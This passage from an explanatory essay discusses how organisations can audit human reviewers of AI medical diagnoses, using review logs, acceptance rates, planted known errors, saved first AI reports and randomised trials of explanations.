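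Much of the burden of human oversight may come from showing evidence badly. Boxes on retinal photographs and highlights in court files both seem to have saved time without an obvious loss of accuracy. But a box wouldn't help in the thyroid example, because the endocrinologist and the AI are already looking at the same nodule and disagree about what it is.

The reply works only if reviewers keep some of the time saved for doubtful cases. If a hospital responds to a 26% faster check by giving each reviewer 36% more photographs, reviewers have no more time for a doubtful case than before. Better evidence also can't settle who should be responsible when a reviewer misses an error, and someone would still have to find the error under the provider groups' proposal.

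### How to tell a quick reviewer from a careless one

An organisation can better judge how well its reviewers check diagnoses if it logs whether they opened the evidence and whether they accepted the automated diagnosis, as well as how long they took. Review times alone are not enough. A reviewer who spends three seconds on obvious lesions may be doing the job well if she spends a minute on doubtful ones, but if she spends three seconds on every case, she is probably not checking.

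A reviewer's acceptance rate is easy to measure and can be a warning sign. If auditors find that the system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer accepts 99% of its diagnoses, she must be missing at least nine errors in every hundred cases. But a 90% acceptance rate wouldn't prove that she catches the errors, because she could be rejecting correct diagnoses and accepting wrong ones.

An organisation can measure missed errors directly by planting some. It gives the reviewer some guesses that it knows are wrong, counts how many she accepts, and corrects them before they can affect anyone. With 50 planted errors and a true miss rate of 20%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If one photograph in a hundred had a planted error, an ophthalmologist working at the speed measured in the laboratory with boxes would see 50 in about 16 hours. At the same rate of planting,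 the engineer in the earlier example, who finishes 48 cases in an eight-hour day, would need more than 100 working days.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the planted figures from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds, such as figures with two digits swapped. He warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. A second expert should therefore also diagnose a random sample of finished cases without seeing the system's guess or the reviewer's decision.

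The log should also keep the system's original diagnosis, which many systems overwrite when a clinician corrects it. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's saved first report on each of 21 skin cases with the physician's final version. The main diagnosis was the same in 15 cases. One physician kept the AI's main diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in two of five. An organisation would want to investigate that difference, although five cases are far too few to judge anyone by.

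Panagoulias and colleagues also report 100% agreement on a broader measure, which counts any overlap between the AI's list of possible diagnoses and the physician's. A case would count as agreement even if the AI listed melanoma last and the physician moved it to the top. That change could alter the patient's treatment, so a useful log would record it separately. The physicians had seen the AI's report before they wrote their own, so agreement doesn't show that the diagnosis was right either.

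With these records, an organisation could also test whether its explanations help. It could hide the explanation in a random tenth of cases and compare review times and missed errors with those in the rest. This would compare each reviewer with herself on her normal work, and because the cases are chosen at random, the order of tasks would not bias the result. For cases with planted errors, hiding the explanation in half would give an answer sooner, because a tenth of 50 is only five.
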